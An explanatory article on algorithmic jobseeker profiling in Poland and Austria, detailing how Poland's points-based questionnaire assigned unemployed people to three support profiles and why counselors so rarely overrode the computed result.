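# Counselor overrides of jobseeker profiling in Poland and Austria

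## Sorting the unemployed by score, and where the counselor comes in

Jobseeker profiling sorts unemployed people into groups that get different support, using a score that a computer calculates from data about them. Poland profiled every registered unemployed person from 2014 to 2019. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), tested a system from late 2018 and planned to use it nationwide, but the data protection authority stopped the project in 2020. Both systems had three groups, and the rules of both gave the final decision to the counselor, the employment-office worker who interviews a jobseeker and arranges support. Researchers in Poland and courts in Austria have examined how much influence counselors had in practice.

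### What an employment office does, and why it rations

A public employment office registers people who are out of work, checks whether they qualify for benefit, and tries to help them find a job. In Poland, county labour offices do this, and they answer to local government rather than the labour ministry. The OECD's *Capacity assessment of the Public Employment Services* counts 340 of them. Austria has a single national service, the AMS.

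Active labour market programmes provide help beyond the cash benefit. They include training, internships, wage subsidies for employers who hire someone, grants for starting a business, and job placement. Jobseekers reach these programmes through a counselor. In Poland, according to Flaszyńska (2020), the counselor is the jobseeker's standing contact and draws up an individual action plan with them. The plan lists what the office will do, what the jobseeker will do alone, and by when. The office must prepare it within 60 days and then contact the jobseeker at least once every 60 days, though a letter or telephone call is enough.

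Offices ration active programmes because they cannot pay for everyone who might use them. Poland had more than two million unemployed in 2012, yet in 2011 fewer than 13% of the registered unemployed received any active programme, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). Staff were scarce too. In 2014 the Polish offices had 95 clients for each employee and 863 for each career counsellor, a specialist post in vocational guidance. By 2022, after a long fall in unemployment, the figures were 48 and 575, according to the OECD.

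Before 2014 Polish law gave priority to groups in particular difficulty, among them the long-term unemployed, the young, the old and single parents. But those groups together covered around 90 per cent of the unemployed, so in practice the counselors chose who got the programmes. Critics objected that the choices were opaque, that they differed from one county to the next, and that offices practised "creaming", which means giving places to the better-skilled people who needed them least. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, record how officials presented an algorithm as the solution to all these problems. The ministry could not give orders to the county offices, but it could propose legislation and supply their software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur read profiling as an attempt to regain control over who got the programmes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*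 points out a tension in the design from the beginning, since the ministry wanted more uniform decisions but also wanted the score to be only advice.

Around 2015, unemployment in Austria was rising and the budget for active programmes was not keeping pace. Bachberger-Strolz's *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz* traces the profiling project to the question of how to target that spending better.

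The economic case for sorting the unemployed is that it can reduce deadweight cost, the cost of helping people who would have found work anyway. If an office can identify these people early, it can spend the money on others. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019), a comparison of OECD countries, gives this as the main way accurate profiling saves money. In the United States, states openly use profiling to ration help. They rank benefit claimants by their risk of exhausting their benefits and refer them to re-employment services, starting with those at highest risk, until the places run out.

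The Polish and Austrian systems spent less both on people with good prospects and on people with poor ones. Deadweight explains only the lower spending on people with good prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) reports a further argument from the AMS, that in its experience expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of people at either end, so the money should go to the middle. This claim can be tested, but Desiere and colleagues remark that countries often fail to test what works for whom, and that budgets usually drive the decisions that follow from a profile.

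### Three ways of sorting people

Some countries leave the sorting to the counselor's judgment. In Germany, the counselor interviews a newly unemployed person for about an hour and then records them as easy or hard to integrate into the labour market. Estonia gives its counselors full discretion and invests in training them. A counselor can consider anything that comes up in the conversation, including details that no form would capture. But interviews are slow and expensive, and Desiere and colleagues note that bias may be harder to detect in a counselor's decisions than in a formula.

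Other countries use fixed rules, which can be very simple. Until October 2018, the employment service in Flanders aimed to see jobseekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. The rule reflected a political priority, youth unemployment, rather than need, since a young person in Flanders is more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same schooling. Poland's system also used fixed rules but was much more complicated. It was a questionnaire, written mostly by officials, with points for each answer. The total determined the jobseeker's group, which Polish law called a "profile of assistance".

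A statistical model takes its weights from records of what happened to earlier jobseekers. It usually uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome (whether a person finds a job within a set number of months) from characteristics such as age, education and past employment. Austria's model worked this way and used only data the authorities already held.

Counselors in Poland and Austria saw much the same thing on the screen, a group for each jobseeker, but one system used points and the other used probabilities. In Poland, officials assigned points to questionnaire answers according to what they believed about employability, so a counselor who disagreed with the result was disagreeing with other officials about what matters. The Austrian model's weights reflected the labour market of the recent past, including whatever inequalities it contained, and produced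 a forecast that one could later compare with events. A counselor who disagreed with that forecast was claiming that this particular jobseeker would do better or worse than similar people had done before.

There is little evidence on whether the counselor is likely to be right. Desiere and colleagues found only a few comparisons, two of which set counselors' forecasts against a model's. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, researchers asked counselors after the first interview how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed. The counselors' guesses were too short on average and varied too little. The model made the same mistakes to a lesser degree and was accurate in about 60 per cent of cases, although the researchers had data on actual durations only up to 150 days and had to estimate the rest. In Sweden, the model identified more of the people who went on to long-term unemployment than the counselors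 did, but it also wrongly flagged many more people, and the overall error rates were similar. The Swedish counselors may also have seen the model's results before giving their own opinion. Neither study settles whether a counselor who has both the score and the interview does better than the score alone, which is the situation that matters for Poland and Austria.

Few countries use only one method. The Netherlands uses a statistical score to decide whom to invite for an early interview, then calls in everyone else after six months under a fixed rule. Austria's AMS kept people under 25 in the middle group even if they scored low, and let counselors move anyone else to a different group.

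### Override, final say and nominal discretion

In a hypothetical case, a counselor interviews a 54-year-old bookkeeper who has been out of work for fourteen months and has a bad back. The profiling system has placed her in the lowest of three groups. The bookkeeper mentions that a local accountancy firm will hire her if she learns its payroll software, but the employment office only pays for that training for people in the middle group. The counselor thinks the classification is wrong, so she changes it, enters a reason and books the course.

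An override is a counselor's recorded change to a jobseeker's computed classification, and the override rate is the share of computed classifications that counselors change. Counselors can make these changes because they have the final say, which is the formal authority to settle a jobseeker's classification regardless of the computed result.

The same counselor might instead work in an office where an interview lasts ten minutes, a supervisor may ask about every change, and nobody has explained to her how the score is calculated. She may well have the same doubt about the bookkeeper but still confirm the assigned group, because she has no practical way to act on her doubt. This is nominal discretion, a final say that exists in the rules but makes little difference to outcomes.

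A low override rate alone does not show that counselors' discretion is nominal. Counselors may agree with the classifications, or they may get the result they want another way, such as by adjusting the answers they type in. Telling these situations apart requires knowing what the counselors knew, how much time they had, and what happened to those who disagreed.

Countries differ in how much say they give counselors. In Ireland the score automatically affects how soon and how often a jobseeker sees a counselor. Sweden and Denmark let counselors decide whether to consult the tool at all. Poland and Austria fall between the two, since every jobseeker the system covered had a score but the counselor could depart from it. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas writes that the designers of the Polish tool intended it as advice and left the decision to the counselor. In Austria, an AMS spokeswoman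 told the German weekly Jungle World that advisers made the final decision on a client's chances.

### What a wrong classification costs

Any score will put some people in the wrong group. The simplest arrangement sorts jobseekers into two groups, at high and low risk of long unemployment, and allows two kinds of error. The office may spend money on somebody who would have found work without help, which mostly affects the budget, or it may fail to help somebody who then stays unemployed for years, which harms the jobseeker.

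In Poland and Austria, the middle group had the best access to programmes, so a jobseeker could lose out from a scoring error in either direction. The picture above assumes that high risk brings more help, as it does in most countries. Desiere and colleagues make the same assumption when they suggest that a high-risk label can be an advantage because it opens services that others do not get.

A jobseeker whom the score rates too low, like the bookkeeper, loses the training that might have proved the score wrong. In Poland, the lowest group, profile III, had no right to any of the regular programmes. The law offered special programmes and outsourced services instead, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that these were hardly available. In Austria, the AMS intended to pass its low-chance group to an outside institution for supervision and to spend less on active programmes for it.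 The records then don't show the error, because someone who was scored too low, gets no help and finds no job looks the same as someone who was scored correctly.

A jobseeker whose score is too high also misses out on support. In Poland, Profile I gave access mainly to job placement, and offered training or a business grant only if the office considered it justified in that case. Austria's AMS planned less support for its high-chance group because it assumed they would find work without training. If that assumption is wrong, the jobseeker loses months before anybody notices.

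In Poland, an override could also put a jobseeker's health insurance at risk. Only 17 per cent of the unemployed received unemployment benefit in 2012, but registration gave all of them free public health insurance. A person in profile II who did not cooperate with the office could lose every entitlement, including the insurance. Profile III carried no duty to look for work, so the insurance came without that condition. Being moved from III to II by mistake was therefore a real loss for somebody too ill to work. A counselor who overrode a profile to open a training course also imposed duties on the jobseeker, which some jobseekers would not have welcomed.

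Profiling errors affect some groups more than others. A statistical model scores a person by the average outcome of similar people. If migrants take longer to find work on average, a migrant who would find a job quickly is more likely to get a low score than a comparable native. Desiere and colleagues regard this problem as inherent in statistical profiling, though less severe in more accurate models, and add that counselors and fixed rules are prone to it too. Where a low score means less help, capable members of a disadvantaged group have the most to gain from a counselor who is willing to disagree with the score.

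### The two cases in outline

In Poland, the labour ministry started work on profiling in 2012. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, parliament passed the statute that created the three profiles on 14 March 2014, and the minister issued the regulation on how to assign them on 14 May. All county labour offices then had to use the system. In 2018, on an application from the Human Rights Commissioner, the Constitutional Tribunal found the arrangement unconstitutional in one respect, because the list of personal data to be used was in a ministerial regulation instead of the statute. The government withdrew profiling in 2019.

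In Austria the idea took shape from about 2015. The public employment service (AMS) announced its system in October 2018 and began testing it in November. The official name was the labour-market-chances assistance system (AMAS), but the press called it the "AMS algorithm". A national launch was due at the start of 2021, but the data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court decided in its favour in December 2020. The authority took the case to the Higher Administrative Court, which overturned that judgment in 2023 and ordered a new examination. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records that the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS on 1 September 2025. The AMS had already deleted the data and everything it had developed for AMAS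 in the autumn of 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said after the ruling that it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

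## How Poland's questionnaire assigned a profile

The act of March 2014 listed the help that went with each profile but did not define who belonged in each one. The labour minister's regulation, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (Minister Pracy i Polityki Społecznej, 2014), in force from 27 May 2014, required county offices to consider a list of factors, using information from the registration record and an interview, and to process that information in the ministry's software. The questions, points and cut-offs were only in the software, and the ministry refused to publish them.

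### From registration to profile

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight of them from the registration record: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, time out of work, and any history of refusing suitable jobs or missing appointments. The counselor asked the other 16 in an interview and entered the answers on an electronic form. Niklas counts only 15 interview questions, one too few for the total of 24 he also gives. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) confirm the split of eight and 16 in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a statistical examination of the algorithm. They add that a jobseeker who refused to take part lost unemployed status.

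Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points. The software added up the points, and a higher total meant lower employability. Jobseekers with 0 to 22 points went into profile I, those with 23 to 59 into profile II, and those with 60 or more into profile III, according to the thresholds Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report from the scoring rules. The maximum was 155. Every woman received one point for her sex, and men received none. A woman whose other answers came to 59 therefore went into profile III, while a man with the same other answers stayed in profile II.

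Once the profile appeared on the screen, the counselor could accept or change it. The office then noted the profile on the jobseeker's registration card and drew up an action plan within the profile's limits.

Several interview questions sounded open, but the counselor could record only answers from a fixed list. One was about what made it difficult for the jobseeker to take up work. Most accounts give 22 preset answers for it, though Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska count 23. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that they included poor education, health restrictions, caring for a child or dependent, low pay, too much competition, and not being convinced of the need to work. The ministry advised counselors to keep the lists hidden, so that jobseekers could not pick the answers that led to the help they wanted.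 The counselor chose the option nearest to what the jobseeker said, and the jobseeker had no chance to correct it.

The questionnaire had no option for some common obstacles, including homelessness, a criminal record, a lack of contacts and appearance, all of which jobseekers mentioned when the ministry tested it in 2013. There was no "other" option either, probably because the software could not have scored it. One counselor told researchers that she ticked "too much competition" for homeless clients if she thought employers objected to the missing address. If she thought the problem was hygiene, she ticked the answer about poor job-search skills and self-presentation.

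Conditional answers caused similar trouble. Another question was about what the jobseeker could do to improve their chances, and its 13 preset answers included commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. Someone might agree to that only for a good wage. The form had no room for the condition, so the counselor had to decide whether to count the answer as willingness.

These difficulties were common. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen counselor in each of 190 offices. Two thirds said that jobseekers had trouble answering some of the questions, and 82 per cent rephrased questions in at least half of their interviews. At least half the time, 61 per cent of counselors heard answers that were not on the lists. Counselors also had little time to clear up misunderstandings. According to ministry data, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2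 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. Two people in the same situation could easily get different totals because different counselors had interviewed them. The ministry had introduced profiling to remove this kind of variation.

### Distance from the labour market and readiness to work

The total combined two scales, distance from the labour market and readiness to work. The first covered things that make it harder to get a job whatever the person wants: age, sex, education, skills and experience, disability, time out of work, distance from possible workplaces, and whether the office and employers could reach the person by modern means of communication. The second covered attitude and behaviour, which under the regulation meant how actively people looked for a job, whether they would adapt to employers' demands, how soon they could start, why they wanted to work, why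 they had registered, and how well they had cooperated with the office.

The published points show what the designers considered a good answer.

| Item | Answers worth 0 points | Answer worth most points |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Higher education | Lower secondary or less: 8 |
| Time out of work | Under 6 months | 24 months or longer: 6 |
| Age | 25 to 39 | 50 or over: 5 |
| Disability | None certified | Serious disability: 5 |
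| Place of residence | Urban area, or large town with suburbs | Village far from the labour market: 5 |
| Main reason for registering | Job offers, training or internships | Pre-retirement benefit: 8 |
| Prospects of finding work | Good, or fair with the office's support | None, the office should find the job: 7 |
| Work at the minimum wage | Would accept it | Would rather stay out of work: 7 |
| Reason to work apart from income | Keeping active, or personal development | None, not even the income: 8 |
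| When available | Immediately | Cannot tell: 8 |

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska use these points to reconstruct the unemployed person the designers had in mind. He is a well-educated, healthy man between 25 and 39 who lives in a city and has been out of work for less than six months. He registers because he wants job offers or training, and he does not expect the office to solve his problem. His motivation comes from within. Working to support a family added one point against the jobseeker, working only for the money added two, and working because other people expected it added six. Wanting health insurance added four points, and a jobseeker who would not have registered if insured elsewhere got another four.

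They also object that the score turned social problems into personal shortcomings, so that a villager with no bus to work was rated less employable. The objection seems weaker for the distance scale than for the readiness scale. A person in a remote village probably does have fewer jobs within reach, and an office that wants to help needs to know that. It is much less clear that someone who works to feed a family will find a job more slowly than someone who wants to develop as a person.

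The designers did not set the points by measuring such effects. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, they adjusted them to raise a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test hang together. For a scale of k questions,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the individual questions / variance of the total score).

If the answers to different questions are unrelated, the two variances in the fraction are equal and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one question also tend to score high on the others, the total varies more and alpha rises towards 1. Changing the points given for each answer changes the variances, so a designer can raise alpha without collecting new answers.

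The designers accepted an alpha of 0.6, below the common minimum of 0.7. Between the 2013 pilot and 2014, they raised alpha on the readiness scale from 0.395 to above 0.7. The distance scale was still under 0.6 in December 2014, when they simulated another set of points that would raise it to 0.661. They then adopted most of the changes. Adjusting the points to raise alpha may explain some odd weights, such as a seven-point penalty for speaking no foreign language and a two-point penalty for being out of work for between one and two years.

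Even a high alpha would have shown only that the answers were correlated, not that the score was related to a person's chances. The method also assumes that a hidden trait produces the answers, as mathematical ability produces correct solutions in a maths test. That makes little sense for the distance scale, since no hidden "distance" causes a person to be 52 or to live in a village. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found no proper test of whether the score measured what it was meant to measure. The ministry's analysts relied instead on the fact that counselors rarely changed the profiles.

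The cut-offs were set in a similar way. Before any analysis, the designers decided what share of the unemployed each profile should contain: 20, 60 and 20 per cent in one version and 15, 70 and 15 in another. They then drew the boundaries so that data from the pilot, and later from the first months of operation, would produce those shares. The boundary was therefore placed at a total of 60 to make profile III the intended size, not because jobseekers' needs changed at that point.

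### One jobseeker's score

An invented case shows how the questionnaire's scores were added up. A 52-year-old former seamstress has only a primary education and speaks no foreign language. She has been out of work for 26 months and lives in a village far from any employer. She tells the counselor that she registered for the health insurance and would not have come if she had it from elsewhere. She sees no chance of finding a job herself and thinks the office should find her one. She has not prepared a job application in the past month, would accept the minimum wage if the commute were manageable, and wants to work because she has to provide for her family. She can start immediately. All her other answers score 0.

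| Item | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Woman | 1 |
| Age | 50 or over | 5 |
| Education | Lower secondary or less | 8 |
| Time out of work | 24 months or longer | 6 |
| Foreign languages | None | 7 |
| Place of residence | Village far from the labour market | 5 |
| Main reason for registering | Health insurance | 4 |
| Would register if already insured | No | 4 |
| Prospects of finding work | None, the office should find the job | 7 |
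| Application prepared in the last month | No | 4 |
| Work at the minimum wage | Under certain conditions | 1 |
| Reason to work apart from income | Providing for herself and her family | 1 |
| When available | Immediately | 0 |
| All other items | | 0 |
| **Total** | | **53** |

With 53 points, she is in profile II. The first six rows, which describe her circumstances, account for 32 of those points, so she could not have reached profile I even with perfect answers to the other questions.

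Suppose that she hesitates over the last question and replies that it depends on the job. The counselor ticks "not able to tell", which is worth eight points. Her total rises to 61, which puts her in profile III. That reply adds more to her score than her 26 months without work. Even with that reply, she would have had 57 points and stayed in profile II if she had named training instead of health insurance as her main reason for registering.

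### What each profile allowed

The difference between 53 and 61 points determined what the office could offer her.

| Profile | Points | Help the law allowed | Longest action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | Mainly job placement; other programmes in justified cases | 180 days |
| II | 23–59 | Job placement, career guidance, training, internships, subsidised jobs, business grants, help with mobility | 540 days |
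| III | 60–155 | None of the regular programmes; optional special programmes and outsourced services | 720 days |

If a plan ended and the jobseeker still had no work, the office had to review what had happened and profile the person again. It could also do so earlier if the person's circumstances changed and either the office or the jobseeker thought the change justified a new profile. The rules gave jobseekers no way to contest a result if their circumstances had not changed.

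The exception for profile I gave offices some freedom, and they had a financial reason to use it. Offices whose clients more often found work after a programme received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. A senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that employees should offer training to motivated clients in profile I because this would improve the office's results, and compared the practice to picking raisins. The exception therefore allowed creaming, which profiling was supposed to end.

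Offices did not have to run the special programmes for profile III, and they outsourced little. Where such services existed, they reached only a small share of people in the profile. Some programmes depended on municipal social assistance centres, but the Supreme Audit Office, the state auditor, reported that these centres showed little interest in joint work. It concluded that the lack of support had helped to entrench unemployment in this group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that the restrictions may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

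*Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) breaks down by profile the recorded help that offices gave between 2014 and 2019, and its figures fit this account. Conversations, advice or information made up about 62 per cent of the entries in profile III and about 36 per cent in profile II. Internship referrals made up 0.8 per cent in profile III and 9.9 per cent in profile II. These figures count acts of help rather than people, so they do not show how many people in profile III received nothing.

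Counselors also spent less time on profile III. In one office they saw some of these clients only twice a year, while they met people in profile II as often as once a week. Staff there believed that most people in profile III had registered only to get health insurance and did not want a job. There was some support for this, since 41 per cent of all those who registered in the first half of 2019 gave health insurance as their main reason. But that figure covers every profile, and someone who needs insurance may also want a job. The scoring also made the belief partly self-confirming, because people who said they had registered for insurance were more likely to be placed in profile III.

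When the ministry surveyed the offices in spring 2016, 287 of the 327 that replied considered the lists of permitted help unsuitable.

### Who ended up in profile III

Niklas gives the distribution as 2 per cent in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. His figures are undated but agree with the year-end counts for 2015 to 2019, when about 2 per cent of the registered unemployed were in profile I, 63 to 68 per cent in profile II, and 29 to 35 per cent in profile III. Profile III was about twice as large as the designers had planned in the 15–70–15 version, and profile I was much smaller.

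Flaszyńska puts profile II higher, at 80 per cent on average. Her data describe the profiles that offices assigned over the whole period, while the other figures describe who was on the register on 31 December. People in profile III probably stayed registered for longer, which would make their share larger in a year-end count. She also found that profile III grew over time and profile I shrank, which she attributes to the economic recovery. As jobs became easier to find, the people still on the register were increasingly those who needed intensive help to find work.

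The people in profile III had little in common. Some had no qualifications, poor health or no practical way of getting to work. Others had given up looking, wanted only the insurance or, in the counselors' opinion, preferred undeclared work. According to AlgorithmWatch, single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely than others to be assigned this profile. This was partly because the questionnaire gave up to five points each for having a disability and living in a remote place. A severely ill person and a person with no interest in working could both be assigned profile III, and the office could offer them the same short list of help.

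### How the points became public

After profiling, the office had to tell jobseekers what kinds of help their profile allowed, but it did not have to show them how they had scored. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) notes that jobseekers did not know what data the system used, which answers the counselor had chosen or how the software calculated the score. One jobseeker, who told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the counselor had simply started asking questions, asked the researcher what the profiles were.

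Jobseekers received nothing in writing that a court could easily examine. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) recorded the Human Rights Commissioner's objection that offices assigned profiles without issuing an administrative decision or having to state reasons.

Counselors had the questionnaire and a ministry handbook on how to conduct the interview. In 2014 the online magazine Dziennik Internautów published both after a leak. The points for each answer became public only later, which suggests that the handbook did not contain them. If so, a counselor who doubted a profile could not see which answers had produced it, or that one ticked answer had added eight points.

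In the summer of 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, used the law on access to public information to ask the ministry for the algorithm. The ministry refused, arguing that disclosure would damage the quality of the measurement and invite abuse. Panoptykon went to court and used the leaked documents in its argument. On 5 April 2016 the Voivodeship Administrative Court in Warsaw ruled in its favour, and the foundation could then publish the scoring rules.

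The ministry had reason to worry about abuse. Flaszyńska reports that the questionnaire began to circulate online and that some people prepared their answers to reach profile III, so that the office would lose interest in them. That would have been a sensible choice for someone like the seamstress if she wanted only insurance. If she wanted an internship, she would have seen from the published points that answering "it depends on the job" could keep her from getting one.

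## Why Polish counselors almost never changed a profile

Polish counselors were critical of the profiling software and could change any profile it computed. But according to early ministry figures, they did so in about 0.6% of cases.

### What a counselor was allowed to do

The act of March 2014 made the county labour office responsible for setting a jobseeker's profile immediately after registration. The provision, which the Constitutional Tribunal quotes, defined the profile as the range of help that suited the jobseeker's needs. The regulation from the Minister of Labour and Social Policy has no rule for cases where a counselor disagrees with the ministry's software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur read the act and the regulation as leaving offices to weigh the listed factors case by case, and cite a 2016 administrative court judgment that supports this reading. On that reading, the score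 was an aid, and the office made the decision based on its own assessment.

The software and the ministry's handbook set the working rules for an override. A counselor who accepted the computed profile did not have to explain why, but to change it she had to type a reason. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a warning, highlighted in green, which reminded her that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". The regulation did not limit the direction of a change, so she could move a jobseeker to a profile with more help or to one with less.

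According to the handbook, a counselor could override the result if she sensed a discrepancy between the jobseeker's attitude and his answers. This suited cases of suspected dishonesty, such as a man who answered that he wanted a job but showed no interest in one. It might also have covered the seamstress in the earlier example, who was willing to work but gained eight points by hesitating over a question. It was of little use for a homeless client whose main obstacle was missing from the form, because nothing was wrong with his attitude or his answers.

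An override changed the result of an interview that had just taken place, based on the same facts. Repeat profiling was a separate procedure that produced a new score after a change in circumstances or an unsuccessful action plan. Niklas writes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, and that the software and the legal text differed on the rules for changing a profile.

### Where the figure of 0.58 per cent comes from

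The usual figure for the Polish override rate is 0.58 per cent, or about one case in 170. The Panoptykon Foundation's October 2015 report on profiling used statistics from 100 labour offices (Fundacja Panoptykon 2016). Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, however, take the 0.58 per cent figure from a letter the ministry sent to labour office directors in 2015.

They do not give the period or the offices that the letter covered. A later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), lists two letters from the minister to the directors, dated 3 November 2014 and 4 September 2015. The figure presumably comes from the second letter, so it would cover at most the first fifteen months of profiling. The software recorded changes in every county office, so the ministry could have made a national count, but it may have used fewer offices.

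The denominator is all profiling cases, so a person profiled twice counts twice. The early months were also unusual because offices had to profile everyone already on the register as well as new arrivals, which left counselors less time for each person than they might have had later.

According to the same letter, 49.3 per cent of counselors had changed a profile at least once. This is compatible with the rate of 0.58 per cent. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counselor. If each counselor had profiled that many people once, that rate would mean 1.4 changes per counselor, or an average of fewer than three for the roughly half who made any. Many counselors therefore knew how to override a profile but rarely did.

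Later figures may have been somewhat higher. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, citing the 2022 article, report that counselors corrected fewer than 4 per cent of results. That is only an upper limit, so it does not show whether counselors became more willing to disagree over time.

### The 2022 study of counselors' reluctance

In a 2022 case study of the Polish labour offices, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska examined whether counselors were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and if so why. They used interviews, documents and statistics. The documents include two editions of the handbook, the minister's letters, the questionnaire with its points, and several ministry reports on profiling data from 2014 to 2016.

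The study found that counselors were reluctant to change profiles, and that their reluctance depended on their work setting. It discusses influences at three levels. National policy was ambiguous about the counselor's role and came with electronic surveillance. In local offices, managers passed the policy on to staff, and working conditions limited what staff could do. Individual counselors differed in how they saw their responsibility for a decision and in their use of workarounds.

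Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, returns to the Polish tool with a mixed-methods study. She argues that earlier research on people who supervise automated systems concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which they work. She lists influences from policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If counselors accepted bad profiles because they trusted computers too much, better training might have helped, but it would have done much less for a counselor who distrusted the result and had no time to write down why.

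### Time and the written reason

The reform gave counselors new duties without easing the staff shortage. In one short-staffed office that researchers visited soon after the launch, an interview took about seven minutes and the office processed 60 to 70 people a day. That adds up to about seven to eight hours of interviews, a full working day for one person.

Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014 and do not seem to have become longer after the backlog ended. In 2015, 69 per cent of them lasted four minutes or less.

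Counselors had to type a reason for changing a profile, so disagreeing with it took longer than accepting it. If a justification that would satisfy a reader at the ministry took two minutes to write, it would have lengthened a four-minute interview by half. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite the written justification as one cause of the low rate of changes, both because it took time and because the ministry could check it.

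Short interviews probably led counselors to doubt fewer profiles, as well as to change fewer. A four-minute interview allowed at most 15 seconds per question, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counselors skipped some questions. Some counselors filled in answers they thought they already knew, for instance by taking a record of refused job offers as proof of low motivation. Interviews often took place in open-plan rooms or shared offices, although the law required privacy. Jobseekers there might well have kept quiet about an illness or a debt, which would have given the counselor less reason to question the score.

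Lack of time probably explains much of why counselors so rarely changed a profile, but not all of it. It would have affected every optional task in the office, whereas the record and the green warning applied only to profile changes.

### Fear of supervisors and inspections

According to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The article reports no case of a counselor who faced repercussions for an override. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also point to the ministry, because its system showed every change.

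Counselors had some grounds for thinking that the ministry would look at their overrides. In a report on the reasons for profile changes, cited in the 2022 study, the ministry analysed qualitative data from profiling in 2014, presumably the reasons that counselors had typed. The ministry may only have wanted to improve the questionnaire, and it had no power to give orders to county offices. But its 2015 letter gave the directors figures on overrides, so the directors knew that the ministry was counting them.

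Overriding a profile was also riskier for a counselor than accepting one, since only an override left a record of her own reasons. If she accepted a wrong profile, she had followed the software and was unlikely to face consequences for the mistake. In *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (2016), an application to the Constitutional Tribunal, the Human Rights Commissioner objected that the act gave jobseekers no adequate way to challenge the setting of a profile. Accepting a profile was not entirely safe, however, as AlgorithmWatch reports that many unemployed people complained through administrative law.

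### What managers wanted

Practice differed between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others the profile was one part of a broader diagnosis. All offices used the same national tool and rules, so local management probably explains much of the difference. A written instruction to leave profiles alone would be stronger evidence, but AlgorithmWatch does not mention one.

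Offices had little to gain from most overrides, so managers did not need to forbid them. A manager who wanted to train a strong candidate in profile I could already use the legal exception for justified cases. Moving somebody from profile III to profile II made more work for counselors, who met profile II clients far more often. One counselor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the third profile was a big plus for her, because she did not have to take care of the people in it and had time for those she could help.

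Counselors also often had little to offer a client after an override. Profile II allowed the client to apply for programmes, but the office might have no money left to fund them. If the client got a place but then found no job, the office's success rate fell, which reduced its chance of extra money. A counselor might reasonably have decided that changing the profile would bring the client little besides new obligations.

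### Trust in the computer

Ministry officials described the tool's output as objective knowledge and counselors' assessments as subjective. This could have encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Niklas found that many counselors regarded the computer as the definitive decision-maker.

A counselor may treat the computer's result as final because she thinks the rules require it, whether or not she believes it is right. Flaszyńska gives some support for this explanation. She recalls staff saying that they could not offer some kinds of help because of the assigned profile, although the counselor assigned the profile and could change it. In her view, the training did too little to explain that the tool was meant to help counselors assess clients, not to replace their judgment, and many offices treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty.

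The 2022 study describes counselors who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, which is also evidence against the idea that they simply trusted the score. Some counselors may have trusted it, particularly if they had little experience of their own to compare it with. But time pressure, surveillance and a misunderstanding of what the rules allowed fit the evidence better as general explanations than misplaced trust does.

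### Getting the result without an override

Counselors could also influence a profile before the software computed it. They decided how to phrase a question, how much to explain, and which answer to tick. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that this gave counselors considerable power over the result, none of which was visible in the computer system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur add that counselors sometimes influenced the profile through the data they entered.

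One hesitant answer had put the seamstress in profile III. Her counselor could have overridden the profile and typed a reason, which would have left a record. Or she could easily have asked the question again in simpler words, ticked "immediately" and arrived at profile II without recording an override. The ministry's statistics would then have counted her as accepting the computer's profile.

Some of this was ordinary interviewing. One experienced counselor said she had to steer the conversation and explain at length the question about improving one's chances of work, because people did not understand the question's purpose. Rephrasing a question is a workaround only when the counselor has a particular profile in mind, and an outsider could hardly tell from the recorded answers whether she did. Until the points became public, counselors also had to guess how an answer would affect the profile.

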